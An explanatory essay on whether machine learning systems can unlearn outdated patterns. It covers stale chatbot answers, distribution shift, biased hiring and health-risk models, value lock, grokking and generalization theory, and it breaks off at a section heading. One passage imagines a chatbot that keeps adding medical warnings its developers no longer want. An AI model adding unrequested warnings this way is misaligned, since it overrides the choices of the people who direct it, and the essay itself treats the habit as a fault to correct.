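# Can Machine Learning Systems Unlearn Outdated Patterns, or Do They Only Reproduce the Past?

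## How a trained model carries its data forward

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of handwritten rules. A developer collects examples of a task, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit them. Spam filters and chatbots are both made with versions of this procedure. The examples are always records of the past, such as emails people sent, loans they repaid or didn't, and sentences they wrote. People have therefore long worried that these programs may only be able to repeat the past, and that it may be impossible to remove an outdated pattern once a program has learned it.

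In May 2025, the Swedish-language service of Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT answered that "Pope Francis is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church", although Francis had died and Leo XIV held the office. The source ChatGPT cited had the right name, according to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The toolkit also records an error with a different cause. Microsoft's Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden was not among them, although Sweden had joined in 2024 and brought the number to 32. Copilot had accurately repeated an outdated news story from 2023.

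Such errors are fairly common, though it is hard to say exactly how common. Journalists found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers they checked for EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, but that figure includes invented facts as well as outdated ones. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found that they still sometimes presented old information as current (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*).

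### Fitting weights to a sample

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights, and everything the model learned in training sits in them. Write x for an input, y for the correct output, and f(x; w) for what the model computes from x with weights w. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong an output is. Given n examples, training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

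(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The search starts with random weights. The procedure computes the loss on a handful of examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and then repeats this with another handful.

For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. It is worth working through what this rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 on an archive in which the words "The Pope is called" occur a hundred times, with "Francis" next in 95 cases and "Leo" in 5. The numbers are made up. If the model gives "Francis" probability q and "Leo" probability 1 − q, its average loss on those sentences is

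−0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q)

and a line of calculus puts the minimum at q = 0.95. So the best-fitting weights copy the frequencies in the archive. A chatbot that always prints its likeliest word will then print "Francis" every time, which is more lopsided than the archive itself. The loss contains no term for which sentence is newer, or for which is true.

That makes training sound cruder than it is, because x can include a date. The same archive will have sentences that open with "In June 2025, the Pope", and after those the next word is almost always "Leo". Weights that fit both sorts of sentence will favour "Francis" after the bare question and "Leo" after the dated one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this condition parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" because both answers sit in the weights). Their definition has two parts. Given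 the plain question q, the old answer is likelier than the new one:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

Given the same question plus a temporal cue c, such as "As of 2024", the order reverses by a wide margin:

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

The definition separates two failures that look the same in a model's output. Either the newer fact never entered the weights, or it did but the older fact outweighs it. It is less settled why the older fact would outweigh the newer one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that text about the older fact has had longer to accumulate, as in the invented archive above, but they could test this hypothesis only indirectly.

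A low average loss on the archive is of little use for its own sake. Developers want low loss on cases they have not collected yet, and to get from one to the other they need an assumption: the training cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, p(x, y). Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Under it, learning theory can give guarantees. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, state a standard one for the rate R at which a model gives false answers. If R̂ is the rate on the n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

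R ≤ R̂ + O(√((d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n))

Here d measures the flexibility of the family of possible models, meaning how many different patterns it could fit. The square-root term accounts for training on only a sample. It shrinks with more examples and grows with flexibility. For very flexible models, or for facts that appear only a few times in the data, it stays large even when the model makes few errors in training.

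The guarantee covers only new questions from the old distribution. Both R and R̂ refer to the same p, so if p has changed by the time people use the model, the inequality may still hold for the old p, but it doesn't apply to the new one. More data from before the change will not help to detect it, because that data includes no cases from afterward.

### How the world can move away from the data

The training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. Distribution shift is any difference between it and the cases that a model meets in use, or p_train ≠ p_use in symbols. To see what sort of difference it is, it helps to split the distribution into two factors:

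p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes which output is correct for a given input, or how likely each output is.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that controls traffic lights using the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic grows, long queues become more common. A queue of thirty cars still behaves as it always did, but the network's training data contains few queues that long.

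In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. The same controller counts as many vehicles in each lane as before, but the traffic develops differently over the next minute, perhaps because a supermarket has opened beyond the junction and more drivers now turn left. The response the controller learned for those counts is now wrong.

Under covariate shift, the old records are still correct but sparse in the places that now matter, so a model that had learned the true relation over the whole range of inputs would lose nothing. Concept shift makes the old records misleading, and a model that fitted them perfectly will be wrong as a result. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, calls concept shift perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to because it changes p(y|x), which is what such a model tries to estimate. The question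 about the Pope is an example of concept shift, since its correct answer changed between 2024 and late 2025 while its wording stayed the same.

Real changes usually combine covariate shift and concept shift. The new supermarket probably brings more cars as well as different turns. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also points to a case in its mathematics where concept shift is undefined. If an input never occurred in the training distribution, p_train(y|x) has no definite value there, so it makes no sense to ask whether the relation has changed. A question about a political party founded last month is out-of-distribution in this way. It is unlike anything in the training data, and it had no earlier correct answer that could have become outdated. A model's response to such a question depends on how its training generalises, which is much of what the dispute is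 about.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the cutoff date

Developers train a modern language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The model gets most of its facts from this stage, along with its grammar and its associations between words and ideas. After pretraining, it can continue text fluently but is not yet a good assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on the web may well be another question.

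After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as answers written by people or people's scores for the model's own attempts. This stage largely shapes the model's manner, including how long its answers are, what it refuses and whether it admits doubt. Because fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights instead of starting over, it adds to what pretraining left behind. Its data also reflects the tastes and instructions of the year when people wrote the answers and gave the scores.

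A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting training text, so its training data contain nothing later. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a set of 18 recurring facts whose "most recent" answers change over time, and lists the answers for a 2023 cutoff. It gives Kamala Harris as the most recent Vice President of the United States, which was right in 2023 but is wrong now. More recently, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and no model with a cutoff before that day can have the handover in its weights.

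The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. People go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before the cutoff are likely to be covered less fully than they will be in a later archive. Once training ends, ordinary use does not change the weights. When a question includes "current" or "now", the model has today's date only if the software around it supplies one.

### Four kinds of outdated pattern

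"Outdated" covers several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from arguing about one with evidence about another.

A stale fact is a single statement that used to be true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model from before 2023 that ranks Paris Saint-Germain above Inter Miami when asked what team Lionel Messi plays for. Stale facts are the easy case in one respect, because each has a right answer that fits in a sentence and that anyone can look up.

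A statistical relation that no longer holds is harder to identify. A sandwich shop near some offices might use ordering software that has learned, from years of receipts, that Fridays are busy. If half the office workers then start to spend Fridays at home, every receipt is still accurate, but the pattern across thousands of them no longer holds. Nobody announces the change, so the owner will first notice it when there is bread left over.

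An old behaviour is a way of responding that a model learned in training and its developer no longer wants. For example, a chatbot might add a warning to every medical answer because the people who rated its drafts once preferred that, and keep doing so after the company decides that the warnings annoy people without protecting anyone. A behaviour can become outdated even if the world hasn't changed, because the standard is what someone wants the system to do. That means it can't be checked against a reference work.

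A pattern that reflects an old social norm or prejudice may still be accurate. Suppose a firm promoted men over equally good women for thirty years, and a model learns from its files to predict who will be promoted. If the firm's managers still behave that way, p(y|x) has not shifted and the model's predictions will come true. The objection to the pattern is moral, because people now judge that the managers should have acted differently. Minimising error on these data rewards the model for reproducing the prejudice, so a person has to decide that the data are the wrong target.

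### Four remedies

In ordinary speech, "unlearning" can mean any repair to these patterns. Engineers have at least four ways to attempt such a repair, and they call only one of them "unlearning".

Retraining means running the training procedure again on newer data, either from scratch or from the existing weights. It is the most thorough remedy and, for a large model, the most expensive, but it does less than one might expect if the old data stay in the training set. An archive that runs to 2026 still contains twelve years of news about Pope Francis. For the sandwich shop, though, retraining on recent receipts alone may be enough.

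Removal, or machine unlearning in the technical sense, aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. It suits cases where information should be gone from the model, such as a private address or a dangerous recipe. On its own, it can't correct a model that still names Francis as Pope, because removing what the model learned about Francis doesn't teach it that Leo is now Pope.

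Replacement overwrites an old answer or habit with a new one. An engineer may change a single fact by altering the model's weights directly, which is called knowledge editing. To change a behaviour, developers usually fine-tune the model further on examples of the behaviour they now want.

Software can give a model new information at the time of use without changing its weights. It either looks up current documents and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval, or just adds today's date. This is quick and inexpensive, and most chatbots with web search rely on it. But the old pattern remains in the weights and can override the new information, as seems to have happened in the Pope case. Retrieval is also only as good as the documents it finds, as Copilot's answer about NATO shows.

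The right remedy depends on the pattern and why it persists. Hossain and colleagues object that retrieval, editing and further training on new data all assume that the newer fact is missing from the model. If the model already contains that fact but the older one outweighs it, a cue that brings out the newer fact may be enough. Prejudice is difficult for all of these remedies because someone must first decide what should replace it, and no newer document can settle that the way a news report can settle who is Pope.

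### Three positions

People who study or criticise machine learning systems give three broad answers to whether these systems can move beyond their training data. The first is that they repeat the past, because a model fitted to old records can only reproduce those records in rearranged form. The second is that training finds general rules, which apply beyond the training examples and which developers can correct when they are wrong. The third is that it depends on the pattern, because a model can carry forward only what the past and future have in common, and how much they share varies from pattern to pattern.

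## The view that learning systems repeat the past

Some people who say that machine learning systems repeat the past mean that a system trained on old decisions will carry on the injustices in them. Others worry that a model trained on a huge archive of text may keep older ways of talking about people in circulation after society has moved on. Few mean that the systems copy their training data word for word. The Swedish political scientist Carl Öhman goes further and argues that people would lose something by relying on such systems even if the output were fair, current and original. Experiments can provide evidence about the claims on injustice and language, but very little about Öhman's.

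### Old decisions as training data

The best-known version of the moral claim comes from Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked in finance and data science before becoming a critic of both. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she writes, "Big Data processes codify the past. They do not invent the future." She thinks that inventing the future takes "moral imagination", which only humans can provide. She therefore argues that people have to deliberately put better values into their models, sometimes at the expense of profit.

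O'Neil explained her reasoning in an interview with the University of Sydney Business School. She uses "algorithm" loosely, for any procedure that predicts success from historical data, and her example is getting dressed. You choose clothes by remembering what you wore in similar weather and how those days went. This assumes that what worked before will work again, which is often true. But you also have to decide what counts as a good day, and someone who wants to stay warm will choose different clothes from the same memories than someone who wants to look attractive. When a company builds an algorithm, its developers choose both the data and the definition of success, and O'Neil thinks they usually choose a definition that suits the company.

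Amazon's attempt to automate hiring is the standard example. From 2014, a team at the company built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Five people who knew the project told Dastin (2018), for his Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the team had trained its models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and each learned to recognise some 50,000 terms.

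By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

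Amazon's engineers edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral. According to Dastin's sources, this was no guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort people. Some arithmetic shows why, with made-up numbers and the assumption that a model learns to predict whom recruiters accepted. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied. Recruiters accepted 20% of the men and 10% of the women, and took no notice of anyone's verbs. Half the men and a tenth of the women wrote "executed". That makes 420 résumés with the verb, of which recruiters accepted 82, or 19.5%. Of the 580 without it, they accepted 98, or 16.9%. So the verb predicts acceptance, although it never influenced a recruiter. Write s for the applicant's sex, and the reason is visible in the formula:

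P(accepted | verb) = Σₛ P(accepted | s) P(s | verb)

The verb is a clue to s, and s influenced the recruiters. Deleting "women's" removes one such clue, but there are probably many others among the 50,000 terms. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training set will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce.

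Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people and that the results were almost random, which would not be a faithful copy of Amazon's old hiring. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Still, the models learned to penalise the word "women's" from the records, without anyone programming them to.

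Better predictions wouldn't have resolved O'Neil's objection either, since a model can make accurate predictions from an unjust pattern. MIT's site on technology and social change gives the example of redlining, in which lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. A model can be accurate there by predicting that residents won't repay.

People learn from the past too. Human decisions helped to make Amazon's applicant pool mostly male long before anyone trained a model on it. O'Neil accepts this, and describes racism as a predictive model that people carry in their minds, run on bad data and seldom check. She says she isn't against algorithms, and that buyers should ask whether a system is better than the human process it replaces. A biased tool could pass that test if the recruiters were worse. A tool is also easier to audit than a recruiter, because an engineer can run thousands of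 résumés through it and change one word at a time.

Even if this reply is right, the corrections still come from people. Amazon's staff judged the ratings unfair by a standard that wasn't in the résumés. Similarly, *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* defends medical models that developers deliberately fit more closely to disadvantaged patients, so that the models work better for them than for others. Such models don't simply codify the past, but they also follow O'Neil's advice, because people chose the values.

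Her claim about codifying the past would be doubtful if models trained on biased records, solely for accuracy and without human correction, were regularly less biased than those records. The claim that only humans have moral imagination is stronger. Refuting it would require a model to arrive at a moral standard that neither its data nor its developers supplied, and that people agreed with on reflection. Whether a model could do this is part of the wider dispute over whether models can make conceptual leaps at all.

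### Value lock

Language models raise a related worry, because an archive of text can be lopsided even if nobody made an unfair decision. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warn of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models locks in older, less inclusive understandings. Social movements work partly by changing language, introducing new terms and retelling old events, and a model trained on last year's text will miss any changes since then.

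Their example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people. As it grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings, connecting them with the new ones. A model trained before these edits would have the older account, but one trained on a later copy of Wikipedia would learn the newer account, even of old events. Retraining doesn't help if a movement gets so little press coverage that it never enters the training data, which may happen.

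"Older" here describes ideas, not the age of the writers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out that internet data over-represents young people and rich countries. To train GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrows the data further. The developers of one large training set removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This excluded pornography, but also some pages that LGBTQ people wrote for each other.

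In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up, but they allowed that fine-tuning might work if someone chose the data carefully and checked the result. Their doubt about retraining is weaker now that the big developers release new models every few months, though a new release doesn't always involve new pretraining.

A harder objection to answer is that the training data contains the critics as well as the views they criticise. A model that has learned both can produce either, much as including the right date in a question about the pope can make it answer "Leo" instead of "Francis". Value lock is then a claim about defaults, the wording and assumptions a model uses when the user hasn't asked for any in particular. Fine-tuning is supposed to change these defaults, and tests of debiasing examine how well it does.

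Researchers could test the lag fairly directly by choosing a subject on which public language has changed a lot, collecting text about it from each of the past fifteen years, and finding the year that a model's default wording most resembles. A match with the newest text would count against value lock on that subject, while a gap that widened with each release would count in its favour. To test for selection, they could compare what models produce about well-publicised movements with what they produce about equally large ones that journalists ignored. Deciding what the model ought to match is harder. Bender, Gebru and colleagues note that men and women differ significantly in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any definition that a developer builds in will conflict with some people's views.

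### Prediction as a conservative force

In 2017, the writer Molly Sauter argued that machine learning is fundamentally conservative. Cory Doctorow's blog post *machine learning is innately conservative* (2020) illustrates her point with a phone keyboard. If you once wrote "Hey darling" to your partner, the phone will suggest "darling" the next time you type "Hey", even if you are about to end the relationship. A program that used the last week's messages might do better, so this example mostly shows the limits of simple software.

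In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2022) argues that human behaviour is ambiguous, changes with context and never quite settles. A system that sorts people has to reduce this behaviour to fixed categories, and the patterns it then finds are often old stereotypes. Her argument doesn't depend on the system making poor guesses, though she also holds that precise prediction of complex behaviour is impossible in principle. She rejects the idea that a developer who leaves the patterns alone is being neutral. As *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises her position, modelling whatever is in the data is itself a choice that reflects values, and talk of "fixing" bias wrongly assumes one correct pattern to find. Birhane would therefore not consider O'Neil's remedy of building in better values enough.

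Predictions can be useful without being precise. A bank needs only a rough estimate of how many borrowers in a thousand will default, and it can make one without understanding any of them. But the bank then turns down particular people, and Birhane's complaint is about what happens to them. Human loan officers also use crude categories, so a fair assessment would have to compare the system's decisions with theirs.

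Her impossibility claim would fail if a model accurately predicted individual lives for years after its training, including the lives of people who changed course. The claim that prediction holds people in place would be much weaker if people with bad scores went on to change their jobs and habits as often as similar people who had not been scored. But that comparison might support her, since some predictions help to make themselves true, as O'Neil argues about software that recommends longer prison sentences.

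### Innovation and beginning

Öhman (2026) argues in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past* that data such as searches, posts and meter readings are traces of things that have happened, and that a model is made of these traces roughly as a pancake is made of eggs, milk and flour. Most debate about AI ethics concerns whether the data carry prejudice into the model. Öhman argues that the dominance of the past would be dangerous even if the system were completely unbiased and made people better off, because it would stall their capacity to begin something new.

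He doesn't deny that AI can produce new things, such as protein structures and mathematical theorems, and he thinks it may one day make interesting art. But he writes that innovation and even creativity are not "beginning".

He takes that word from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called the capacity to begin "action". *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically* (Ohly, 2024) sets out her theory. Action takes place directly between people who differ from one another and recognise each other as free. It interrupts an existing chain of causes and starts a new one. One of Arendt's examples is forgiveness. Someone who has been wronged has reason to retaliate, which would continue the quarrel, whereas forgiving lets both people do something else. Action in this sense is different from originality, since a person can forgive with the familiar words "I forgive you", and a program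 can find a proof that nobody has seen before without standing in this kind of relation to anyone.

For Öhman, whether something counts as a beginning depends on who does it and among whom, which the output alone can't settle. New theorems from AI therefore don't count against Öhman's argument, although they do count against the view that models can only rearrange old material. The drawback is that the argument makes no prediction about what AI systems will be unable to produce.

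This view has force because of what people might give up by following a system's predictions. Uppsala University's *We buy a sense of security from machines* (2025) reports a thought experiment by Öhman in which a young couple ask an AI coach whether to stay together. The coach has all their data, calculates a 98% chance of disaster, and has already found each of them a better partner. Öhman stipulates that the coach is right, but he still thinks the couple lose something by obeying it, because people become who they are through courage and faith in each other.

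In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, Öhman (2025) uses a court as another example, drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to authors taking turns to write a novel. Each has to respect the earlier chapters, but also decides what they mean for the story now. If judges leave that decision to a system trained on old rulings, the past determines its own interpretation. Öhman would object to this even if earlier generations had been "flawless saints" and the system were more accurate than the judges.

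But human judges learned the law from old cases too, and their upbringing shaped the rest of their views. Ohly answers a general form of this objection. Prior knowledge informs people's opinions, he writes, but doesn't determine whom they agree with, and a child is already an individual before its surroundings begin to shape it. He presents this as a point of logic, but it is unlikely to persuade a reader who thinks that human choices also have causes going back before birth. That reader will see only a difference of degree between a judge and a model. Ohly also observes that ChatGPT tends to balance both sides, but this doesn't help his argument much, since developers can train a chatbot to take a side.

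Öhman excludes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any prior data, from his argument. He leaves open whether synthetic data, which models generate, are traces of the past in his sense. He also admits that he hasn't explained how something past can also be present.

A philosopher could object to Öhman that people can still begin something new, in Arendt's sense, after hearing a machine's advice. The couple can hear the figure of 98% and stay together anyway. Researchers could test whether people in fact hand over their decisions by comparing judges who use AI tools with judges who don't, and counting how often each group departs from precedent and gives reasons of its own. If the two groups did so equally often, Öhman's fear about the courts would be hard to defend, even for someone who accepts everything he says about data.

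## The view that they learn general rules and can be corrected

Some researchers think the critics underrate what it takes to predict data well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that to predict the next word well enough, a model has to capture whatever in the world led people to write it, including their thoughts and feelings. He argued that the model could then work out what someone wiser than anyone in its data would write. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argues separately that a bad pattern is easier to remove from a program than from a person.

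### Learning addition and memorising sums

Sutskever's idea is easiest to test on arithmetic. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37. A program could either store the answers to all 12,769 (113 × 113) such sums in a table or apply one rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this task to show that a table and a rule can fit the training sums equally well, although only the rule gives the right answers to sums left out of training.

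In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 30% of these sums. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as expected from memorising. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

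They then worked out what the network was computing. It turns each number a into an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combines the angles for a and b using standard trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest when c is correct. On a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, which reinforce each other only at the right answer. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance.

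The network ended up with the rule partly because the training procedure penalised large weights. The rule formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, which the penalty then removed. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without such a penalty did not switch from memorised answers to the rule.

Large language models are under a similar pressure because they are small compared with their data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no rule to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Developers trained one model of that size on around 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. On real text, Morris and colleagues' models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then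 memorised less as they learned reusable patterns. The storage figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts it at only about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of transformers, which would leave even less room for copying. A model can still memorise some passages word for word, but not most of its data.

Learning theory also connects compactness with success on new cases. Suppose K bits are enough to write a model down. As before, let R̂ be its error rate on n training examples and R its error rate on new ones. In the simplest textbook version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

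R ≤ R̂ + √((K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

A model that fits its data well, and has a short description relative to the amount of data, will do nearly as well on new cases. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) proves the first informative guarantees of this kind for language models, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends them to models with 70 billion weights. The 2023 paper finds that the guarantees improve as models get larger, and concludes that larger models can't just be better at regurgitating their training data. This is good evidence against the cruder claims that models only copy. But the 2023 guarantees hold only for new cases from the same distribution as the training data.

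A network may also learn a rule that predicts well but isn't the one that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted accurately, even for solar systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed little more than that to predict forces in general. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the data they tested.

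Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to how Vafa and colleagues had built their model. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so two neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training, and it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Johannes Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces. If a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, the ellipse would no longer describe the orbit, but the law of force would still apply. Data from undisturbed orbits fit both rules, and the model learned the more general one only when the researchers limited which positions it could use.

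### What "only interpolating" means

Critics sometimes say that models only interpolate, meaning they fill in gaps between training examples and can't go beyond them. The usual mathematical definition uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

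By this definition, models hardly ever interpolate, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, point out. Each example is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. A new example is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the training examples in even one direction, and there are far more directions when d is large. For N points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a known theorem says that as d grows, a new point will almost surely fall inside the hull if

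N > 2^(d/2) / d

and almost surely outside it if N is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small photograph has many more than 100 pixels.

Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked three standard image collections. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more pixels. Because a network works with features it has learned, such as edges and shapes, instead of raw pixels, they repeated the test on the 512 features that a trained network computes for each image. With ten features chosen at random, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for the other two collections.

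So the claim that models only interpolate is false in its standard sense, and models can do very well while extrapolating. But this is weaker evidence of their ability than it sounds, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and an ordinary photograph of a dog can fall outside the hull just by having a slightly unusual combination of pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even without distribution shift. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". Balestriero and colleagues themselves ask for a better definition.

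Critics could make their claim more precise by dropping the geometry and saying that models succeed only on cases from the training distribution. The addition network gives them some support. Its training data probably included every number many times, and the unseen sums were gaps in a table that the data had partly filled. The network learned a real rule, but it could not detect when the rule stopped applying. If someone switched to a clock with 109 hours, it would go on adding as if there were 113.

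### Grading results instead of copying people

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the grades it receives. Sutskever describes the usual procedure in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and the grade for that solution then serves as the training signal for every step.

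This makes the system less dependent on past records, because the grader checks whether an answer works, for example by running a program against tests. The system can get full marks for a method that appears nowhere in the archive, and it gets none for repeating a common old mistake. Programs that learn games by playing against themselves rely on the same principle, as does much recent AI mathematics.

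People still choose the problems, though, and the model's first attempts come from its pretrained weights. Sutskever suspects that companies take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want their models to do well on. He compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who did well after 100. Although he argued in 2023 that prediction leads to understanding, he now says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

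Many important questions also have no grader of this kind. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a patient needed more care than she got. Developers then have to grade against a recorded outcome instead, and if past injustices affected that outcome, the grades may reflect them too.

### Repairing a biased score

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two of his studies. For the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand sent fictitious résumés in response to job advertisements. Those with typically white names got 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. The work took months, and it didn't show which firms were at fault or how to change their managers' minds. The second study was of a computer program, whose output he and his colleagues could examine for hundreds of thousands of patients.

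*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how an American hospital used that program's patient risk scores. The hospital enrolled its sickest patients in a care scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

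At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

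The developers had left race out of the inputs. The trouble came from the target, because the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and users treated this as a measure of need. Write S for the score and Y for an outcome. A score is calibrated across the two groups if

E[Y | S, Black] = E[Y | S, white]

This was roughly true when Y was cost but false when Y was illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Newer data would not have helped if spending still followed the same pattern, because the program was already predicting spending correctly.

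The researchers then trained three models of their own, changing only the target. The table shows how the highest-risk 3% of patients differed between the models.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
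| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share but made predictions of cost somewhat less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to build a target that combined health and cost, using information already in the old records, and this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

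The hospital's doctors did much less to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

An earlier study of bail also supports the idea that a model can improve on the people whose decisions produced its data. American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial, partly by predicting what they would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges with an algorithm that makes this prediction. A later paper that Mullainathan co-wrote cites the study as evidence that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. A model trained to imitate the judges would have learned to do the same. But the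 comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done, so the judges' past choices determine which outcomes are in the data.

### Who notices, and who chooses the target

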